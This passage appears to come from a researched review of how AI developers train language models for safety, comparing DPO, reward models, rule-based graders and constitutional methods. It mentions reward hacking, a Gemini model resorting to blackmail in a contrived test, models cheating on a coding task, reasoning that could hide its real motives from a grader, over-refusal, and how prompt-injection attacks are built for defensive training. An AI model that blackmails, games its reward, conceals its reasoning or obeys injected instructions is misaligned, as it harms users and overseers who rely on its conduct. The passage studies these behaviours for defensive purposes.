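The overall figure looks neutral because the biases point in opposite directions, although the religion bias was measured on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. Of the 16 separate reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. Another reward model, ArmoRM-8B, looked almost unbiased on a test that swapped "he" and "she", but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. The wording of the prompt also changed many results. A developer therefore needs to run several tests and break down the results by group.

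The study also included 11 policies trained with DPO, and their implicit rewards showed little preference for or against gender stereotypes. This may not mean DPO is fairer, because the policies came from different models and data, and a reward that distinguishes poorly between sentences would also score close to neutral.

Detecting a fault in a reward model is easier than correcting it, because a correction usually requires new labels. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a safety reward model that takes written rules as input along with each response, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the reward model. They trained it on real conversations paired with stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. On two benchmarks with unfamiliar rules, it scored 94.6% and 75.8% on F1, a measure that falls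 with both missed violations and false alarms. They report that models trained against it balanced helpfulness and safety better than existing methods. When the rules change, however, a model that has already learned the old ones still has to go through reinforcement learning again.

### Pessimistic reward models and ensembles

The usual defence against reward hacking is the KL penalty, which discourages every unfamiliar response, including good ones. A pessimistic reward model instead lowers the scores of responses that the data give no reason to trust. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimise

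(average score of its own favourite responses − average score of reference responses) + w · (loss on the preference pairs)

The first part of the formula lowers the scores of the reward model's favourites, which are the responses it scores highest among several samples. The second part, with weight w, keeps the scores consistent with the human comparisons. In the example with the flattering response, no comparison supports the score of 5, so lowering it doesn't contradict any of them. Lowering the score of the good response would contradict the comparisons in which people chose it.

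On Reddit summaries, best-of-N sampling beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. The team also ran PPO against the pessimistic model with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original data, but its summaries were still about as good as DPO's or better, so a large KL divergence is not always a sign of reward hacking. The experiments covered only summaries and film reviews, so we don't know whether pessimism would also protect against errors about safety.

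A developer can train an ensemble of several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This relies on the models disagreeing when one of them overrates a response. For example, three reward models might score a flattering response at 5, −1 and 0, and a good one at 2, 2.2 and 1.8. The first model alone would favour the flattering response, but the good response has the higher average (2 against 1.3) and the higher minimum (1.8 against −1).

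An ensemble of reward models fails when all its members make the same mistake. Members that start from the same language model and learn from the same labels will probably share the biases that Christian and colleagues found. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Rafailov and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Does a better benchmark score mean a safer policy?

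Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scores safety separately from five other skills. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The safety prompts test whether it can tell when a model should comply or refuse. These were some of the leading results in 2025.

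| Model | Safety | Following precise instructions | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 96.7% | 66.3% | 84.6% |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1 70B) | 96.4% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge | 88.1% | 61.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, used as a judge | 89.5% | 41.9% | 82.7% |

The dedicated reward models did much better on safety than on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". This fits the idea that clear safety cases are easy to judge. It also means a high overall score is weak evidence of good performance on safety, since the leading models differ mainly on other skills.

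A higher benchmark score does lead to better results when the reward model only selects among finished responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87, but none of the seven tests measured safety.

With PPO, a reward model's benchmark score had little relationship to the trained model's performance. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model against 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before preference training and 60.3 after DPO on the preference data they used for their own reward models. PPO reached about the same level as DPO with any reasonably good reward model, whether that reward model scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark, and the best PPO run did better than DPO. Performance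 dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the model being trained, even if the reward model ranked near the top. A team that downloads the leading reward model could therefore do worse than if it used DPO.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, reports that its scores match the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO much more closely.

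Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with higher scores on the original RewardBench were better at recognising safe responses (rank correlation 0.67) but no less biased about gender. They did not train any policies, so they could not test whether a better judge of safety produces a safer model. The closest evidence on that is still the small best-of-16 test by Ivison and colleagues, in which a much better judge made little difference.

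## How much of a model's values does preference training set?

Nearly every comparison of DPO with a separate reward model so far started from a model that had already been through SFT. If SFT has already settled how a model answers contested questions, the choice between them matters less than people in the debate assume. In the most direct test, SFT set most of the models' stances, and training on two widely used preference datasets changed them much less, with or without a reward model. Preference training can still change values a great deal, but that seems to require pairs whose preferred and rejected responses express different values.

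### Tracking stances through training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' answers to value-laden prompts changed during training. It tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The 550 prompts cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, each model answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of a sample of 25,000 answers.

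Each SFT run used one of two general instruction datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, while Alpaca's responses tend to be agreeable. SFT on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers about abortion by 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alpaca raised it by only 0.10 and made supportive answers more common. With WildChat, the neutral share was close to its peak on every topic within the first 9% of training. Neither dataset was designed to teach values, so a developer who picks SFT data for general helpfulness may be setting many of the model's stances without meaning to.

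Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO or SimPO. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same preference pairs. The table shows how the share of neutral answers changed at each stage for Llama 3 3B, with UltraFeedback as the preference data.

| Topic | SFT on WildChat | PPO after SFT | DPO after SFT | SimPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
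| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of preference training minimal. That is fair for abortion, but on climate change SimPO reversed nearly all of SFT's shift towards neutrality. On average over the three topics, SFT moved the neutral share by 0.45, PPO by 0.11 and DPO by 0.12, so the stage of training mattered much more than whether there was a separate reward model. Results with HH-RLHF were similar.

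The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets express much the same values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair often differed only in style or tone, so the labels contain little information about which stance people prefer.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues tested what happens when the labels do contain that information by building a dataset of 9,453 response pairs. They took prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one response in favour and one against. They labelled the supportive response as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing response throughout the other.

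On immigration, training towards support raised Llama 3 3B's share of supportive answers by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, and PPO left it unchanged. Training towards opposition raised the share of opposing answers by 0.46 with DPO, 0.08 with PPO and 0.02 with SimPO. (The paper's main text gives the 0.46 as a change in support, but its appendix shows that support fell by 0.06.)

Immigration is one of 11 topics, and the appendix reports the other ten. The table shows the rise in the preferred stance, averaged over all 11.

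| Starting model | Stance preferred in the data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Opposition | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Opposition | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama or Qwen after Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
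| Llama or Qwen after Alpaca | Opposition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The figures in the last two rows could belong to either Llama or Qwen, because the appendix lists identical shifts for both models after Alpaca. One set is probably a copying error. Either way, the figures contradict the paper's summary that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT, since PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model further towards opposition than DPO did.

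### Do the explanations hold up?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. But DPO's loss is derived from an objective with the same penalty, and they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. These settings aren't strictly comparable, because the effect of PPO's penalty also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Still, because both methods share the penalty, it can't easily explain why only DPO shifted the model's values.

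The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is another possible explanation. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, so their learning rate for DPO was 20 times as high as for PPO and SimPO. DPO was also the only method that produced large shifts in both directions when training started from WildChat. The experiment holds the data constant but not the training settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

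The learning rate can't explain everything either, since PPO shifted the Alpaca model's stances at the same low rate. Part of the difference may come from what the policy wrote during training. PPO can reinforce a stance only if the policy sometimes expresses it, and models trained on Alpaca took sides more often than those trained on WildChat. However, the WildChat version of Llama already supported immigration fairly often, and PPO still didn't increase that support.

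Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO's target margin, the gap it aims for between the preferred and rejected responses, keeps the updates modest. But when they varied the margin, the shifts stayed about the same. The low learning rate is a simpler explanation.

They also argue that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and only partly instils others, because its gradient is strongest when the preferred response is already probable. But at the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, however probable its responses are.

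The starting point also matters because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities. If training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by ten, a stance that starts at 40% rises to 87%, while one that starts at 5% rises only to 34%. In the experiment, Qwen fits this pattern, with an average rise of 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition. Llama doesn't, since opposition rose slightly more than support, although opposition may not have been the rarer stance on every topic.

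Bhatia and colleagues also misstate the effect of β in DPO. A smaller β weakens the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, whereas they write that it keeps the model closer. A smaller β could slow the movement in a short run, because it also scales down the gradient of the loss, but a developer who lowered β to protect a model's values could end up making them easier to change.

### A safeguard or a failure to learn?

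PPO's stability can help or harm safety. Every label in the controlled experiment favoured one side, so a method that left the model's stance unchanged had failed to learn what the labels were meant to teach. That failure would help if the labels came from careless or hostile annotators, as with PPO's smaller loss of safety on the Chatbot Arena votes, but it would be a problem if the developer were trying to correct a harmful stance the model had learned in SFT.

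Developers can't count on this stability anyway, given what PPO did to the Alpaca model. Those who want it can probably get it from DPO too, with a lower learning rate or a higher β. If a developer wants PPO to change a stance and it doesn't, they should first test the reward model on pairs it hasn't seen. If the reward model can't tell the two stances apart, PPO had no signal to learn from. If it ranks them correctly, the problem is in the reinforcement learning, and a weaker KL penalty or a higher learning rate may help.

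Stances are also a crude measure of values. Opposing immigration for economic reasons counts the same as opposing it for cultural reasons. The measure may have failed on racism, where training Llama with DPO towards opposition raised the share of "supportive" answers by 0.18. The prompts are questions about opinions, not requests for dangerous help, so PPO and DPO may affect refusals differently than they affect stances.

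### Gemini with only pretraining and SFT

Evidence from much larger models supports the same conclusion about safety. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compared two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version had been through only pretraining and SFT on Gemini's own data. The other was the production version, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

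The researchers measured how often the models answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones and made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas. They also checked whether the models cheated when asked to speed up a program, and had AI judges look for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. Across these tests, the SFT-only models scored much like the production models. The researchers had not expected this and now plan to work on safety at the SFT stage.

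Google DeepMind cautions that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Many of the problems that the AI judges flagged in user conversations were probably false alarms. One reader of the post pointed out that the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Another suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, or that the tests may miss the properties it changes. If so, the result reflects how Google trained these models and is little evidence of what reinforcement learning can do.

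### Why deleting bad examples often fails

In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reports that if SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. The paper examines three traits of Gemini after SFT: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

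The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, keeping the prompts fixed and varying which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, both traits largely disappeared. Distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

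They then tried to remove the two traits from the data with Gemini's answers. For the date trait, they selected the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for the blackmail trait, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait in each case, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The thousands of remaining Gemini answers apparently still contained enough of the behaviour to teach it, perhaps in milder forms that a filter doesn't catch.

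A developer who wants to remove a behaviour should therefore supply better answers to the relevant prompts, not just delete the bad ones. Preference pairs also supply a better answer, so they may be more effective than filtering, but the researchers did not test this.

The follow-up also complicates the claim that SFT matters more than reinforcement learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the answers, is a production model that had been through reinforcement learning. SFT on its answers could pass on behaviour that reinforcement learning had created. The researchers conclude that once one model has learned a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, it is easier to transfer to later models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list both studies as part of an effort to bring alignment research into production Gemini models.

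### When later training changes more

Preference training can make a model a lot safer when SFT has left it unsafe. Safe RLHF and the PPO runs by Xu, Fu and colleagues both started from Alpaca models that often responded unsafely. Training on data that distinguished safe from unsafe responses made these models almost always safe. This fits the results from *Value Drifts* and Gemini, because preference training has less effect if SFT has already taught the model to refuse, and little effect if the preference pairs don't differ in values.

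Reinforcement learning can also affect a model's behaviour when its rewards are unrelated to values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. Between pretraining and SFT, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

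On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. But on five of seven conversational tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same. Of the other two tests, the first copy did better on one and the second did better on the other. On agentic tests, all three copies had similar average scores. Scores on every conversational test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI concludes that further reinforcement learning outweighed the documents' effect outside situations like those they described. The experiment compares reinforcement learning with training on these documents, not with SFT, so it doesn't directly contradict the Gemini result.

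Later training can also make a model less safe. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that reinforcement learning can introduce unexpected misalignment, for example through reward hacking or deception. They study whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations can instead produce good behaviour beyond the training tasks.

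Early training also had lasting effects in other experiments. The documents in OpenAI's experiment came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports that adding more documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

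The starting model also matters for general instruction following. *Select Before Use* (2026) proposes choosing the reference model by estimating how well it already fits the preference data. With a widely used training recipe, a better choice raised the length-adjusted win rate by up to 67.6% (relative). So when two studies reach different conclusions about DPO and PPO, differences between their SFT models may be part of the reason, whether the studies measured safety or helpfulness.

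## What do AI developers use to train for safety?

Developers of recent models usually combine methods rather than choosing between DPO and a separate reward model. Several of the best-documented recipes use SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, and in the most open of them, all the data labelled as safety data goes into SFT and DPO. Many developers also use an AI grader that scores responses against written rules, an option the debate tends to leave out.

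Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about post-training (everything after pretraining). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Nvidia publish detailed recipes, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe most of their methods in general terms. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an eight-stage recipe in detail, notes that developers often describe post-training in no more detail than a system card, a public summary of a model's abilities and risks.

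### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, released the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so we can trace safety through the whole training process. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two lines of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

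| Stage | Safety prompts, Think 7B or shared data | Safety prompts, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89,642 of 2,268,468 (4%) | 110,295 of 2,152,112 (5%) |
| DPO | 11,881 of 200,000 (6%) | 26,671 of 259,922 (10%) |
| Reinforcement learning | None of 104,869 | None of 171,950 |

For SFT on the Think models, Ai2 took safety prompts from an earlier project and had DeepSeek-R1 write the responses. For DPO, it always marked Qwen3 32B's response as preferred over that of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without comparing the responses. This works for reasoning, where the larger model is reliably better, but the larger model's response to a dangerous request isn't necessarily safer. The Instruct data also include pairs for which GPT-4.1 judged several responses and the worst became the rejected one.

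The reinforcement learning stage uses a variant of GRPO without a reward model trained on preference pairs. Programs check mathematical answers, run code on test cases, and verify explicit constraints in instructions. For open-ended chat, Ai2 prompts Qwen3 32B to score each response. The criteria in the published prompt include helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity, but not safety. Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty and GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, a step that can exaggerate tiny differences between scores.

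The next table gives scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. IFBench tests how well the model follows kinds of precise constraints that it was not trained on.

| Model | Safety | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5, 89.9, 87.6 | 27.4, 29.3, 32.3 | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1, 88.9, 89.5 | 29.7, 36.3, 39.7 | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 |
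| Think 7B | 65.8, 67.7, 70.7 | 30.0, 28.3, 41.6 | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 64.8, 65.3, 68.8 | 37.0, 34.4, 47.6 | 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 |

The largest gain in general chat came from DPO, which raised AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 16 points. The largest gain in following precise instructions came from reinforcement learning, which raised IFBench by 8 points but lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 4. Neither changed safety much on average. "General instruction following" therefore covers at least two skills here, each helped most by a different stage.

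The largest change in safety came from SFT. Ai2 built Instruct 7B by taking the SFT-only version of Think 7B and running SFT again on the Instruct data. The safety score rose from 65.8 to 89.5. Part of that rise may come from the model answering without written reasoning, but the result fits Google DeepMind's finding that most of Gemini's measured safety comes from SFT.

Reinforcement learning also produced one large gain in safety. Ai2 later extended the Think 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data and released the result as Olmo 3.1. IFBench rose to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although none of the prompts were labelled as safety data. Ai2 doesn't comment on the safety gain and describes most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged. Some of the general chat prompts may have been risky, and the AI grader may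 have marked down harmful answers. Better reasoning may also have helped the model apply what it had learned about safety in SFT.

Ai2 doesn't always run every stage. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses only SFT and DPO for a preliminary Instruct version of a later model, reusing the Olmo 3 Instruct data for both.

### Nvidia and other open developers

Nvidia relies much more on reinforcement learning. The three main stages described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) are SFT, reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, and finally learning from more than ten specialised teacher models. None of these stages is DPO.

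All three stages include safety training. The SFT data contain about 135,000 safety examples, 45,000 in English and 15,000 in each of six other languages. To write them, Nvidia matched each prompt with a policy on how to respond and had a model reason about the guidelines before answering. It translated the English examples, translated them back, and discarded those whose meaning had changed, about 10 to 15% per language. Safety is also one of the task types in the reinforcement learning stage.

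One of the teachers specialises in resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a support ticket that a user wants summarised might contain a hidden instruction to delete a customer's record. Nvidia had one model rewrite such attacks until another model followed the hidden instructions, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. During training, a simple program checks whether the model makes the tool call that the attacker wanted. This reward requires no judgement about values, so Nvidia uses neither a reward model nor an AI grader for it.

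In the final stage, the main model writes a response and the relevant teacher supplies a reward for every token:

reward = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token twice the probability the student does, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Like DPO's implicit reward, this is a log-ratio of two language models' probabilities, but it is computed on responses the student has just written.

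For chat, Nvidia uses a generative reward model, a learned model that reasons in words before it scores a pair of responses. Like the configurable reward model from Jiang and colleagues, it can take written principles as input, so Nvidia can change the principles without retraining the model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the main reason for this design is that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Nvidia trained that reward model partly on artificial safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar set-up, with safety prompts and ordinary chat prompts in the same training stage.

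Ultra's score on IFBench rose from 62.3 after SFT to 78.4 after reinforcement learning and 81.7 at the end. None of the 11 benchmarks used to compare the stages measures safety, so we can't tell which stage made the model safer.

Other developers order or combine the methods differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, and then a final alignment stage. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, including for safety, and found that it worked especially well when the model represented the two responses in a pair very differently. DeepSeek trained R1 in January 2025 with GRPO, using learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and fixed rules for reasoning tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team combined fixed rules, an AI grader and a learned reward model in the last stage of reinforcement learning for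 Qwen3, released a few months later. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released newer models and may have changed their methods.

### Rule-based rewards

An AI grader can replace part of what a reward model learns from human labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI did this for refusals. They were concerned that annotators without precise instructions may produce labels that make a model too cautious or judgmental, and that a change in policy can require costly relabelling.

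The method breaks the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "refuses the request" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability p that each statement is true. Each statement has a weight w, which can be negative, and the policy in training receives

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + …

The method combines a prompted grader with an ordinary learned reward model, which provides the helpfulness score. There are only a few weights to fit, so a small set of ranked examples is enough. PPO then trains the policy as usual.

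Suppose a user asks for instructions to build a bomb and the grader is certain about every statement. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−3) | Gives forbidden details (−5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | No | No | Yes | −2 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0 | Yes | Yes | No | −1 |
| Plain refusal | −1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |

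For a harmful request, the helpfulness score alone would rank the full answer highest, and a preference for refusals wouldn't rule out a refusal that lectures the user. The rules rank the plain refusal first. For a harmless request, other rules apply, and refusing lowers the total score.

Mu and colleagues report that a model trained with written rules had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety. F1 here penalises both unsafe responses and needless refusals. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the result supports written rules over unguided human labels but doesn't test DPO.

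### Deliberative alignment

With rule-based rewards, only the grader uses the rules. In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering.

Training starts from a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The researchers give it a prompt together with the relevant part of the policy, and it writes out its reasoning and a response. A grader that also has the policy scores the results, and the researchers keep the best ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these examples, which teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same kind of grader scores the model's responses to safety prompts. The researchers withhold the model's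 reasoning from the grader at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks safe could teach the model to hide its real reasons.

No human has to label individual responses. OpenAI found that o1, which it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the improvement can't all be credited to the method. Some unsafe behaviour remains, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model and proposes a correction applied when the model answers.

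OpenAI's current models seem to follow the same general approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that reasoning helps them follow its policies. The card attributes improvements in alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to how responses are graded in reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was more helpful on legitimate ones. In internal tests of prompt injection hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.2% to 99.8% after training against an automated attacker.

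The card's training section doesn't specify whether the safety rewards come from a learned reward model, a prompted grader or both, or whether OpenAI also trains directly on preference pairs. Because so many things changed between models, the safety gains can't be attributed to a particular method.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic has used written principles to train Claude since the first Claude models, a method it calls constitutional AI. TDWI (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, critiques its answer against the principles, and rewrites it, sometimes several times. Anthropic then uses the final versions for SFT. In the second, the model writes pairs of responses, and an AI model judges which response in each pair follows the principles better.

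Anthropic's original 2022 version used the prompted grader's judgements to train a reward model, which generalised from them and guided reinforcement learning. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Anthropic reported that human judges found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and that it tended to explain its objections where the other model had been evasive.

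In January 2026 the company published a new constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes it as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though the document keeps a few absolute bans, such as on help with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to create several kinds of training data. Some help it learn and understand the constitution, while others consist of relevant conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

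Developers can use a ranking to train a reward model or to create preference pairs for DPO. Anthropic's description fits both uses, so it isn't evidence that Claude's values depend on a separate reward model.

### What happens when the rules change?

Written rules can save a company much of the relabelling when it changes what it counts as harmful, but the amount of work depends on which stage of training uses the rules.

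| Method | What judges the responses | Work needed after a change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, open-ended chat | Prompted grader | Edit the prompt, repeat reinforcement learning |
| Rule-based rewards | Prompted grader and learned reward model | Edit the rules, refit a few weights, repeat reinforcement learning |
| Deliberative alignment | Prompted grader with the policy | Edit the policy, recreate the SFT data, repeat SFT and reinforcement learning |
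| Original constitutional AI | Prompted grader, then a reward model trained on its labels | Edit the principles, recreate the data, retrain the reward model and the policy |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, chat | Learned reward model that takes principles as input | Edit the principles, repeat reinforcement learning |

DPO can benefit from written rules too. A developer could have a grader relabel old preference pairs under new rules and then rerun DPO, much as Ai2 used GPT-4.1 to judge pairs for Olmo 3. The advantage comes from the written rules and a capable grader, whichever method then trains the policy.

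Graders also make errors. In the multilingual experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, GPT-4 missed about half of the harm that native speakers saw, and clearer rules might not have helped it recognise a local slur. Nvidia found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in its reward models, especially the smaller reward models. Having the reward models reason before scoring reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

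### Why developers mix methods

A developer training one model for many purposes needs several kinds of reward. Tests can check code and a short program can count words, but neither can check whether a reply to a grieving user is tactful. When Ai2 ran reinforcement learning only on precise instructions, the model's instruction-following scores rose but its general chat scores fell. Adding other tasks, including chat scored by an AI grader, prevented that drop.

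DPO can also improve a model when more imitation no longer does. Ai2's Olmo 3 model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. More SFT, on responses by Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with the same responses preferred over much worse ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Reinforcement learning then worked better from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

| Training of Olmo 3 Think 7B | Average score |
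|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Budget also affects which method developers use. For Instruct 7B, Ai2 used 16 GPUs for DPO and 64 for reinforcement learning, and the first reinforcement learning run for Think 7B took about 15 days. Ai2 stopped the longer 32B run while scores were still rising because it ran out of computing resources. A team with less money might reasonably stop after DPO even if it believed reinforcement learning would make its model safer.

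Developers also reuse existing data. Ai2 carried safety prompts over from one project to the next, and Nvidia took the preference and safety data for Cascade 2 from Nemotron 3 Nano. The order of training also reflects engineering more than any theory of values. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in turn. Six months later, Nvidia had so many tasks that each one supplied only a small part of every batch, so it added the specialised teachers for Ultra.

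Developers' practice is therefore weak evidence for the common view. A company that has built reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding can add safety prompts with little extra work, so its choice to train safety there doesn't show that DPO would have failed. Ai2 left labelled safety data out of reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show that DPO is better for safety either. Among these recipes, Ai2's comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning on Think 7B comes closest to a controlled test, but the two stages used different data, and none of the ten benchmarks in the average measured safety.
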